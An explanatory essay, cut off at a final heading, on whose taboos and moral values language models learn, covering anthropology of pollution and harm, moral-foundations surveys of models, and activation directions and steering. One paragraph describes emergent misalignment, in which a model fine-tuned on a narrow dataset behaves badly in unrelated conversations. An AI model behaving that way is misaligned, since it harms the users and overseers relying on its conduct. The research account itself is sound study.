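# Whose taboos language models learn when they acquire a sense of evil

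## Taboo, superstition, harm and evil

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from written text. They learn grammar and facts, but also what people condemn, fear and avoid, which differs between societies. Numbers are a simple example. Readers of the Book of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible, know 666 as the sinister number of the beast. In Chinese and Japanese, the word for 4 sounds like the word for death, and some buildings in East Asia skip the fourth floor. The number 88 is lucky in China, where the word for 8 resembles a word for getting rich, but neo-Nazis in the West use it as a code for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet.

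Most of the text that models learn from is in English. A model trained on it would probably treat 666 as bad, because English-speaking novelists and film-makers use the number as a sign of the devil without explaining it. It is harder to predict how the model would treat 88, which appears in English text as a neo-Nazi code, as a lucky number in China and as the number of keys on a piano. English writers also mention the fear of 4, but usually as something that other people believe, so a model could learn that the taboo exists without treating 4 as bad itself. These are guesses based on how English writers use the numbers, and only experiments on models can show whether they are right.

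### Four notions and where they blur

In these examples, "bad" can mean taboo, unlucky, harmful or evil. A taboo is an act, word or object that a group forbids or avoids, whether or not it harms anyone. A superstition is a belief that something brings good or bad luck when no causal link exists, such as the fear of the number 13. Harm is injury to someone's body, mind, property or rights. Evil is the gravest kind of moral wrong. People in any country condemn it, think someone should stop or punish it, and usually see ill will behind it. The fear of 4 is little more than a superstition, since hardly anyone thinks a person wicked for living on the fourth floor. The neo-Nazi 88 is a taboo that grew out of enormous harm.

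The definitions can be hard to apply to real customs. Most Europeans would object to shoes on a dining table on grounds of hygiene, which is a matter of harm. In *Purity and Danger*, the anthropologist Mary Douglas (1966) revived an old definition of dirt as matter out of place. Shoes are not dirty in themselves, but they are dirty on the table, as saucepans are in a bedroom. On this account, dirt requires a set of ordered relations and a breach of that order. People avoided dirt long before anyone knew about bacteria, and Douglas argued that Western housekeeping and the pollution rules of Hindu castes differ only in detail. In this view, the rule against shoes on the table is a taboo that people justify by hygiene.

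Douglas held that nobody can interpret pollution rules piecemeal, because each makes sense only within a whole scheme of classification. The pig is unclean in Leviticus because it has a cloven hoof but does not chew the cud, which puts it outside the class of animals with both traits. A reader who meets only the ban on pork does not learn the scheme behind it. A language model that meets the food rules of a small Indian caste in a few English sentences may be in much the same position.

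Drawing on E. E. Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork, Douglas describes two beliefs of the Nuer, cattle herders of what is now South Sudan: that incest brings on a skin disease, and that adultery gives the wronged husband back pain. Neither act causes the illness, so both beliefs are superstitions by the definition above. They are a hard case, though, because they also help the Nuer settle moral questions. Nuer kinship is complicated, and a man may not know whether a woman counts as a forbidden relative. He can wait to see whether the disease appears if he thinks the risk is slight, or make a sacrifice to avert the danger if he knows he has run the risk.

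Pollution beliefs don't exactly match a people's morality, though. The Nuer are horrified at incest between mother and son, yet they tolerate "a little incest" between distant relatives, and Douglas had the impression that they regard the pursuit of other men's wives as a risky sport. They consider disrespect towards one's father very wrong, but don't believe it brings illness. Douglas explained that a father controls the herd and can deal with his son himself, whereas people tend to invoke pollution where an offence would otherwise go unpunished. She also observed that pollution depends on whether the forbidden contact took place, regardless of intention. This makes it somewhat different from evil, since someone who asks whether an act was evil usually wants to know what the person meant by it.

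### A widow's fish and a family's dog

Harm seems the firmest of the four notions, and some psychologists have based all of morality on it. In *The Righteous Mind*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes how Elliot Turiel, who studied moral development, told children about other children who broke rules. Turiel then asked whether the act would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it or if it happened in another school. Children as young as five usually said that a boy without his uniform would be doing nothing wrong in a school that didn't require one, but that a girl who pushed a boy off a swing would be wrong anywhere. Turiel concluded that children everywhere distinguish moral rules, which concern harm, rights and justice, from conventions.

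Richard Shweder, an anthropologist who had worked in eastern India, suspected that this was a Western way of dividing things up. Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987), in *Culture and moral development*, compared Brahmin and "untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town, with families in Hyde Park, the university neighbourhood of Chicago. They wrote 39 very short stories and held 600 interviews. Both sides condemned some plainly hurtful or unfair acts. They parted over stories such as these:

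- a widow eats fish
- an eldest son has his hair cut the day after his father's death
- someone eats beef

Nearly all the Americans thought acts of this sort were permissible. Most of the Indians, even the five-year-olds, judged them wrong everywhere and thought this could not change. The Indians also accepted some acts that the Americans considered obviously harmful or unfair. The Americans, who lived in Chicago, judged foreign customs by their own standards too, and thought a country would be wrong to limit what widows may eat.

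Turiel replied that the stories meant different things in the two places. Hindus in Bhubaneswar regard fish as a "hot" food that stirs sexual desire. They believe that a widow who eats it is more likely to sleep with someone, which would offend her dead husband's spirit. To them the act has a victim, while an American would see none. This makes the case hard to classify by harm, since two people can agree that harming others is wrong and still disagree completely about the act because they hold different beliefs about fish and spirits. Shweder's team could not rule out this explanation because they had not asked people whether anyone in the stories was harmed.

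Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, put that question to 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, prosperous Porto Alegre in the south and poorer Recife in the north-east. In their stories, people break taboos without injuring anyone, which Haidt calls harmless taboo violations. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with the rags. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man buys a dead chicken every week, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it.

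After each story, the interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt and whether seeing the act would bother the listener. They also asked two questions to separate moral judgment from distaste: should someone stop or punish the person, and if people in one country often do this and people in another never do, is one of those customs bad? The table gives the adults' answers, averaged over the five stories.

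| Adults | Stop or punish | A bad custom anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, students | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, students | 19% | 14% |

Judgments differed greatly by class in every city but little between cities. Haidt later noted that they varied much more between classes within each country than between Brazil and the United States. The city did matter when the researchers counted only answers from people who saw no harm in a story but were still bothered by it. In this group, Philadelphians were less likely than Brazilians to call the custom bad everywhere, though the gap between classes in Philadelphia was still 60% against 10%.

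The chicken story is a hard case for the concept of evil because the man bears nobody ill will and harms nobody else, though 37% of adults thought he was harming himself, typically by risking illness. In each of the three cities, 87% of the lower-class adults called the custom bad in any country, about as many as said so of pushing a child off a swing. Brazilian students also judged the two acts at fairly similar rates. Only the students in Philadelphia distinguished sharply between them, with 67% condemning the push everywhere and 23% the chicken custom. These percentages don't measure how serious people thought each act was, since someone can think an act wrong everywhere without thinking it very wrong. But universal condemnation is one of the usual marks of a serious moral wrong, and these results show that people can apply it to an act in which they see no injury.

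People seem to have mostly accepted that the acts were harmless. Adults named a victim other than the person who did the act in only 13% of cases. The kissing siblings were an exception, as a majority foresaw some harm to the pair or to their parents. Outside the elite student groups, people's feelings about a story predicted their verdict better than their view of the harm did.

In Philadelphia, the groups that the table separates by class also differed in race and religion. The students were all white, and the interviewers found them on a walkway at the University of Pennsylvania. The lower-class adults were all Black, and the interviewers approached them outside a nearby McDonald's. Most of these adults were Baptists, while the students were Jewish, Protestant and Catholic in equal parts. Haidt and colleagues accept that groups like these differ in dozens of ways. With 30 people in each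 group, the study is good evidence that the groups disagree, but it does little to show whether schooling, money or religion is the reason.

### The WEIRD sample and the six foundations

Psychologists call the societies they have studied most WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The Pennsylvania students fit this description. The people outside the McDonald's lived in the same city but agreed with poor people in Recife about the dog and the chicken. This makes it harder to call a model's values "Western". People who write a lot of English text, such as journalists, academics and programmers, presumably resemble the students more than the people outside the McDonald's, so a model could lean towards the morality of educated Westerners and be a poor guide to what most Westerners think. Western text also has purity rules, including many in Leviticus.

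Shweder came to describe three kinds of moral concern. One protects individuals and their rights. Another upholds duty, rank and community. In the third, people are souls that must stay clean. Haidt drew heavily on this scheme for what he and others call moral foundations, kinds of moral concern that people everywhere may have but weigh differently. The current questionnaire, the MFQ-2, measures six of them. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, who gave it to language models, list them as follows:

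- Care: avoiding physical or emotional damage to another person.
- Equality: equal treatment and equal outcomes.
- Proportionality: reward in line with merit or contribution.
- Loyalty: cooperation within one's own group and competition with others.
- Authority: deference to legitimate authorities and the defence of tradition.
- Purity: avoiding contamination and degradation of body and spirit.

People rate the questionnaire's 36 statements from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). One of the loyalty items reads: "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country." The dog and chicken stories mainly involve violations of purity, and the flag story mainly involves a violation of loyalty. Turiel's moral domain lies mostly within care and the two kinds of fairness, and someone who cares only about these will find little to object to in any of Haidt's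 stories.

### How a model picks up an association

Nobody hands a model a list of taboos. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers a little, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher one. In symbols, training lowers the average of

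−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it after reading everything before. If demons often turn up shortly after 666 in the training text, a model that expects demons after 666 will predict better. It needs no opinion about the Book of Revelation.

Learning to predict text also teaches the model who disapproves of what. The model should expect no outrage when it continues a butcher's recipe for beef, but it probably should when it continues a devout Hindu's letter about the same meal. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting both writers accurately and gives it no reason to favor either view. But if the training text contains a thousand recipes for every such letter, the model gets much more practice predicting the butcher's point of view, and it should treat that view as more likely when a passage gives no clue about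 its author.

Post-training, the later stage, turns the text predictor into an assistant using examples, preferences and rewards. People write sample answers, or people and other models compare answers and pick the better one, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. At this stage the model does acquire something like a point of view, because it must answer as one character rather than as whoever wrote the page. A skew in its moral judgments could therefore come from the original text or from the tastes of those who chose the answers, and it is impossible to tell which from its replies alone.

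One can also look inside. As a model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, its activations, often thousands of them at each step of the calculation. Such a list works like a set of coordinates: it fixes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some concept or trait varies. Suppose a researcher records the activations for many cruel passages and many kind ones, and subtracts one average from the other:

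v = (average for cruel passages) − (average for kind passages).

For a new passage with activations h, the quantity h·v / |v| measures how far the passage lies towards the cruel end. The researcher can also use steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, to see whether the writing becomes crueller. If it does, the direction has some causal effect on what the model produces. A persona vector is such a direction for a character trait, found by comparing activations when the model shows the trait and when it does not.

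Once researchers have found a direction for evil in a model, they could measure where the family's dog, the widow's fish and 666 fall along it. A model that had absorbed the morality of the Pennsylvania students would place eating the dog near other unusual meals, while one that had absorbed the morality of Bhubaneswar might place the widow's fish closer to betrayal. However, a passage could score high because it is disgusting or spooky rather than evil, and a researcher who picks only English examples of evil builds an English idea of evil into the measurement.

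What a model counts as evil matters for safety because of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow dataset behaves badly even in conversations unrelated to the subject of that dataset. If this happens because the narrow examples activate a general notion of evil, then a model whose notion includes harmless taboos might start to behave badly in general after being trained to break one, and the taboos that trigger this might differ between models.

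One view is that a language model learns a Western morality, since Westerners wrote most of its training text and set most of the standards for a good answer. Others think it learns chiefly what most cultures share, such as the condemnation of murder and treachery, with local taboos as a minor addition. A model may also learn many moralities from its training text but act on only one. Sceptics of such comparisons object that much of the evidence comes from questionnaires, which they say do not reveal a model's morality.

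## The view that models learn a Western morality

Researchers who hold this view point to who writes the text that models learn from. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) criticized other researchers for comparing language models with "humans" without specifying which humans. Societies differ widely in trust of strangers, respect for authority and loyalty to the local group, and people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies are often at one end of the range. People in these societies also produce far more than their share of the text that AI companies can collect, because people elsewhere are less likely to be literate or use the internet. Companies then train their models to avoid harmful or offensive content, but societies also disagree about what is harmful. Atari and colleagues called the likely result "WEIRD in, WEIRD out" and expected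 much of what models write about morality and politics to sound bizarre to billions of people.

They tested the idea with the World Values Survey (WVS), which asks adults around the world about subjects such as religion, family, politics and trust. They used answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations, collected in the survey's seventh wave from 2017 to 2022. They put the questions to OpenAI's GPT, collected a thousand answers to each, and compared GPT with the national populations on 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

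In their main analysis, they first measured how strongly GPT's answers correlated with the average answers of each nation's people. They then compared this similarity with an existing measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 nations with data, similarity tended to fall as distance increased, with a correlation of −0.70 (−1 would be a perfect negative correlation).

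GPT's similarity to a nation correlated even more strongly with the nation's income per head and its score on the UN's Human Development Index (0.85 for both). GPT may therefore have learned the outlook of rich, well-connected societies, most of which are Western, rather than anything specific to the West.

Atari and colleagues also tried two tasks that have little to do with morality. In one, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and pick the two that belong together. WEIRD people tend to choose hair and beard, which are in the same category, while people elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, which are used together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, the researchers asked GPT for ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". GPT mostly listed personal traits,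 as WEIRD people do, although most people are not WEIRD and many would mention their family or their role in a group.

GPT was most similar to Western populations, but on two of the statistical dimensions that the researchers extracted from the survey, it was an outlier from all the human populations.

### Chinese models and American answers

Nearly all the early evidence came from American models, so American engineers might have been the source of the Western morality. Chinese models are a good test because China's government requires them to embed socialist values. Haslett and colleagues compared ten American models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with ten Chinese models from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot.

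Each model answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) and 19 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers asked in English and in Chinese, using prompts that gave the model Chinese nationality, gave it American nationality, or mentioned no nationality. They repeated each combination 20 times and averaged the answers. They compared these averages with MFQ-2 answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people, and WVS answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people.

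They measured likeness by cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two sets of ratings and ignores how high the ratings are overall. Here are some made-up ratings of the six foundations:

| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Group A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Group B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

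The first step is to subtract each profile's own mean:

- Model: m = (2, 1, 1, −1, −1, −2)
- Group A: a = (2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2)
- Group B: b = (0, −1, −1, 1, 0, 1)

The cosine of two profiles is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. A profile's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

cos(m, a) = 10 / √(12 × 10) ≈ 0.91

cos(m, b) = −5 / √(12 × 4) ≈ −0.72

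A value of 1 means that two profiles rise and fall in the same pattern, 0 means that their patterns are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposites. The model's profile is very similar to group A's and rather unlike group B's. Without the subtraction, the two figures would be 0.98 and 0.82, because lists of positive numbers look fairly similar by this measure. Haslett and colleagues also divided each profile by its standard deviation, which leaves the cosine unchanged. They used all 36 questionnaire items rather than six averages, and compared each model with each participant separately.

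The subtraction also discards how high a group's ratings are overall, so people who rate everything highly can look indifferent to care. Group B rates care at 4, only one point below the model, but 4 is also group B's average, so its adjusted rating for care is 0.

On the WVS questions, the models' similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones (about 0.29 versus 0.32). On the MFQ-2, the gap was about 0.18, with no detectable difference between Chinese and American models. Matching the language to the participants raised similarity by about 0.04 on the WVS and less than 0.02 on the MFQ-2, and matching the persona had effects of about the same size.

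Haslett and colleagues conclude that all 20 models answered more like Americans. But on the WVS, five models refused certain questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 attempts, so the figure of 0.30 comes from the other 15. Some of the five answered when given a persona, but GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 are missing from both WVS analyses. Only the MFQ-2 results cover all 20 models.

On the MFQ-2, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. This could happen if the Chinese participants varied more among themselves, because no average would then be close to many of them. The researchers found that all 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did. Even so, part of the MFQ-2 gap may come from how varied the two groups were rather than from whose morality the models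 had learned.

To find out what produced the gap, they removed one foundation at a time and measured the similarity again. Only removing care brought the models closer to the Chinese participants relative to the Americans, and it closed about a third of the gap. The models and the Americans rated care above every other foundation, while the Chinese participants rated it only average relative to the others. They may still have rated care highly and, like group B, rated several other things just as highly.

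Haslett and colleagues could only speculate about why Chinese models would answer like Americans. About half of the text on the web is in English. Some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek, though that would not explain why American models answer that way too. Developers also commonly train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an emphasis on harmlessness could easily raise a model's ratings for care.

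A model's origin does seem to matter for politics. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people and judge how favourable the descriptions were. The judgments differed between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West, and between languages. A Chinese company presumably has much stronger reasons to control what its model writes about politicians than what it writes about divorce, so the two results are compatible. An earlier study, which Haslett and colleagues discuss, found Chinese models more collectivist than American ones, but it tested only two models from each country and its only human sample was 30 Chinese students.

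Comparing two nationalities also doesn't show which Americans the models resemble. Haslett and colleagues describe the models' answers on homosexuality and corporal punishment as liberal, and suspect that standard training methods spread the values of a narrow group of people. A model with the views of the Pennsylvania students in Haidt's study would probably look American in this comparison.

### Fare-dodging and casual sex

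The WVS questions cover very different kinds of act, and the skew varies between them. For *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) took 13 of the questions that also appear in the European Values Study, a sister survey. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, these questions in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. If the model's answers in Urdu draw on what Urdu speakers have written, they should follow opinion in Pakistan.

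The model's answers did vary by language, but they didn't follow local opinion very well outside the West. The match was best for English-speaking and Western European countries. WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries also came out closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group tended to grow slightly. The researchers sorted the acts into four domains:

| Domain | Acts | The model's answers |
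|---|---|---|
| Civic rules | Claiming undue benefits, fare-dodging, tax cheating, bribery | Near-total condemnation, stricter than people in most countries |
| Personal and bioethical | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to the range of WEIRD countries in every language |
| Social order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people in non-WEIRD countries |
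| Political violence | Political violence | Generally more accepting than people, and more varied |

The personal and bioethical acts fit the Western view best. Vicario and colleagues attribute most of the convergence between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries to this domain, but they are inconsistent about its direction. In one passage they describe the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries. Elsewhere they say that its answers moved towards the WEIRD range and that people in WEIRD countries accept these acts more, which would make the model more permissive than people elsewhere. The permissive reading agrees with the results of Haslett and colleagues, in which models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did.

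They also waver on the social-order acts. They report in their results that the model was consistently more accepting of these acts than people outside the WEIRD countries were, but they see no strong distortion along cultural lines in their discussion.

A simple Western skew does not easily explain the model's answers about civic acts. GPT-4o-mini judged acts such as fare-dodging more strictly than people did almost everywhere, whereas a model that had absorbed Western opinion should be about as lenient as Westerners are. This may be because developers do not want an assistant to approve of tax fraud or bribery. Nor does a Western skew easily explain the answers about political violence. People in nearly every country reject it, but the model's answers in many languages were closer to the middle of the scale, perhaps because the phrase can cover anything from a riot to a revolution.

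These results come from one small model and only 13 questions, split across four domains, one of which contains a single question. But Haslett and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer and larger models. Homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and taking undue government benefits contributed most to the WVS gap in their study. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants were, but less accepting of corporal punishment and benefit fraud, so the Western skew is not a general permissiveness.

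### Advice for a new wife

People ask chatbots for advice about their families, but seldom for a rating of casual sex from 1 to 10. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas and put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which newer models have since replaced. In one, the husband of a woman married for six months expects her to give up her career. In another, someone's family is already planning their wedding to a person they feel nothing for.

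The users supposedly came from ten countries. Some prompts were in English and some in the local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from the scores a World Values Survey (WVS) figure for how individualist people in the user's country are on a related question.

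On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India, +0.68 for Germany and −0.43 for Japan. Of the ten dilemmas, the one about the new wife's career had the largest gap, at +1.85, followed by the arranged marriage at +1.78. The gap was close to zero, at −0.04, when a religious event clashed with a career opportunity. When an employee wanted to contradict a manager, the models tended to advise caution, which produced the only clearly negative gap among the dilemmas, at −0.26. Jeripity Venkata suspects that this caution comes from human-resources guides and similar professional writing.

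Jeripity Venkata proposes that the models have learned an outdated stereotype of Japan as a hierarchical, group-minded country. The study's own figures suggest a simpler explanation. The advice averaged about 3.9 for Nigerian users and 3.7 for Japanese users, so the models treated the two almost alike. The survey figures average about 2.1 for Nigeria and 4.1 for Japan, which accounts for nearly all the difference between the two countries' gaps between advice and survey (+1.85 for Nigeria and −0.43 for Japan). On four of the ten dilemmas, Japan's survey figure is 5.00, the highest possible, so no answer could have been more individualist.

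There are reasons to distrust the survey figures. According to the paper, a figure of 1.00 or 5.00 means that a country's average lies at the end of the question's scale. Several countries have such figures, which would require everyone surveyed there to have given the same extreme answer. The figures may instead show how countries rank against each other, in which case subtracting them from a score for advice makes little sense. The paper also uses the survey's question about divorce to assess advice on the arranged marriage and on another dilemma about an unhappy marriage. It gives that question's number as 45, but Haslett and colleagues and Vicario and colleagues both list divorce as number 185. If Jeripity Venkata used the wrong question, the large gaps for marriage mean little, and the gaps for Nigeria and Japan are also partly wrong.

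The scores for the advice do not depend on the survey. One of the two scoring models rated the emphasis on personal autonomy at about 4.6 out of 5 on average, with high ratings for every dilemma. The advice did change for some users, averaging about 3.0 on the main scale for Indians and 4.2 for Germans. It varied more with the user's stated nationality than with the language of the question. When users from the same country wrote in their own language instead of English, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist and Gemini's was slightly more individualist. The study is decent evidence that these assistants favour the individual's own choice in most family matters, although the scoring models may share the same leaning. It doesn't show how far the advice differs from what people in each country believe.

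### What models expect of Moroccans

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the moral values of people in 48 countries and compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* reports that the models did poorly. This is a separate problem from any preference for Western values in a model's own answers, since a model could have that preference and still know accurately what people elsewhere think. The full study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 as *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*.

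Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the human participants had answered the six-foundation questionnaire and that the researchers adjusted the results to match the age and sex of each country's population. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate every item, ten times per question, and ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google. They measured the overall error for a country by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between estimated and actual scores on the six foundations. This measure does count how high the ratings are. In the made-up example above, the model's distance is about 1.4 from group A and 5.7 from group B.

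The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations. They underestimated equality and purity in most nations, especially the less Western ones. Across all the foundations combined, they overestimated the moral concern of people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated that of people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The preprint used a slightly different sample of 93,198 people, and its abstract singled out only care as too high and purity as too low.

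The overestimate of authority makes sense as the kind of bias the researchers had predicted from human psychology, in which people see more good qualities in groups like their own than in others, though it is surprising if one expects models to picture Westerners as free-thinking individualists. A writer who knows a country mainly from foreign news reports might also overestimate how much its people value authority. Mohammad Atari, a co-author of the study who also led *Which Humans?*, told Dolan that models may estimate moral values more accurately for countries with greater press freedom.

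Zewail and colleagues also surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, questioning both the people and the models in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The researchers then replaced the six foundations with a theory that treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate, such as helping one's family and returning favours. They found the same pattern in data from 63 countries.

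The main survey took place online, so its participants may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. If such people also hold more Western views, the models' estimates for the whole population of Nigeria or Morocco could be less accurate than the study found.

The study shows that the models have a skewed picture of other societies, as one would expect if most of their information came from Western writers. It did not test the models' own judgments of right and wrong, which are separate from their estimates of what others value. Someone who underestimates how much Moroccans care about purity may still care a great deal about it personally.

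### From survey answers to the widow's fish

Most harmless taboo violations fall under the purity foundation, and Haslett and colleagues count low purity ratings as part of the Western skew. If that is right, a model should not rate it as wrong for a widow to eat fish or for a family to eat its dead dog. Its concept of evil would mainly cover cruelty and injustice. It might still learn a few taboos that Western writers take seriously, but it would learn hardly any of those held in Bhubaneswar.

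The best support for this view comes from models' answers about homosexuality and casual sex. These are private acts between willing adults, and people who condemn them often appeal to purity or tradition rather than harm. Haslett and colleagues found that the models' answers on both were closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. The more plausible reading of Vicario and colleagues' results is that GPT-4o-mini took a Western position on such acts whatever language the researchers used.

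The purity scores give the argument less support. When Haslett and colleagues removed purity from the MFQ-2, the models did not move closer to the Chinese participants relative to the Americans. Care was the only foundation that helped explain the gap. This may be because the comparison was with China. People in India, Nigeria or Morocco might differ from the models much more on purity, but the study had no participants from those countries. Haslett and colleagues also discuss a study by Meltem Aksoy in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral gave higher purity ratings in Western languages, such as English and French, than in Chinese and Japanese. If English text caused low purity ratings and each language brought its own morality, one would expect lower ratings in the Western languages.

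General questions about purity are also a poor way to identify particular taboos. The 19 WVS acts do not include eating beef, cutting one's hair after a father's death or living on the fourth floor. Even some of the Philadelphia students said the chicken custom was wrong everywhere. A model with exactly the students' morality would still have some taboos about food and sex, which could not be identified from its overall purity score.

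It is harder still to infer an idea of evil from these ratings. The WVS measures whether people consider an act justifiable, not how wicked they think it is. GPT-4o-mini placed fare-dodging near the bottom of the scale, where most people would also put murder, yet hardly anyone considers fare-dodging evil. A model could therefore rate the widow's meal as never justifiable and still rank it as no more wicked than fare-dodging.

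## The view that models learn a morality most cultures share

The surveys used as evidence of the Western skew mainly cover acts that people in different countries judge differently, such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. They don't cover acts like torturing a child or betraying one's own village to its enemies. A model could give American answers about divorce and still have learned an idea of evil that people in Nigeria or Pakistan would recognise.

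The argument for this view is that most cultures condemn cruelty, betrayal and theft from one's own group, and people writing in any language record that condemnation. A model that learns to predict their text will therefore learn what they condemn. Most of a model's idea of evil would then be shared across cultures, and the taboos of particular places would add only a little. The large share of English in training text would matter little, because a model trained only on Hindi would learn nearly the same core morality. GPT-4o-mini's near-total condemnation of bribery and tax cheating fits this view.

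### Seven virtues in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for common values in ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living among a people. They see morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to predict seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere would praise. For example, two farmers who want the same field can avoid a fight by agreeing that it stays with whoever had it first, so they expected respect for property to count as a virtue.

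The researchers chose 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographic writing, among them the Maasai, the Serbs, the Hopi and the Trobriand Islanders. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year and knew the language. A search for passages about ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 works. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then went through the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant, and the three resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

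They ended up with 962 moral judgments, of which 961 were favourable:

| Behaviour | Favourable paragraphs | Societies (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Returning favours and avenging injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Bravery | 101 | 32 |
| Respect for superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 17 | 9 |
| Respect for property | 218 | 54 |

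The one unfavourable judgment came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom a person who stole openly could win admiration for showing no fear of others. Seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk as valuing property. The low counts in the table are partly due to limited records, since the researchers found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43). Fairness is rare partly because they counted only the division of disputed goods, not general praise of sharing.

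The near-perfect score is partly due to the coding rules, which counted a paragraph as favourable if it merely mentioned "property rights" or "family loyalty". The count therefore partly reflects the vocabulary of ethnographers. But the readers were also looking for contrary cases, and they would almost certainly have noticed a society that despised people for helping relatives.

The seven do not include cruelty, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Curry and colleagues predict that harm has no fixed moral value. They expect people to condemn an unprovoked attack, approve of punishment and self-defence, and see nothing wrong in some of the harm that rivals do to each other in war or courtship. In a comment printed with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that an unprovoked punch in the face would be a serious offence in any community, though he offered this as an intuition.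 Some older evidence on serious offences in general comes from a survey that Newman published in 1976, which Curry and colleagues list in a supplement. People in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia largely agreed on how to rank antisocial acts and how severely to punish them.

The ethnographies also don't show how much of a culture's morality is local. Only 761 of the 3,460 paragraphs (22%) contained a moral judgment about the seven behaviours. Some of the others were presumably irrelevant, but the researchers mention finding many further concerns, such as chastity, laziness, some forms of purity, and what gods and ancestors expect of people.

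Anthropologists have long distrusted lists of universal values. In a 1947 statement that Curry and colleagues quote, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association granted that every society has ideas of right and wrong, but warned that one people may regard as antisocial what another regards as a human right. The objection applies to the seven virtues too, because each label covers very different rules. Curry and colleagues accept that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that some people owned other people. Where slavery was accepted, someone who helped a slave escape counted as a thief. Mary Douglas's argument against interpreting pollution rules piecemeal supports much the same objection.

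### Moral directions in fourteen models

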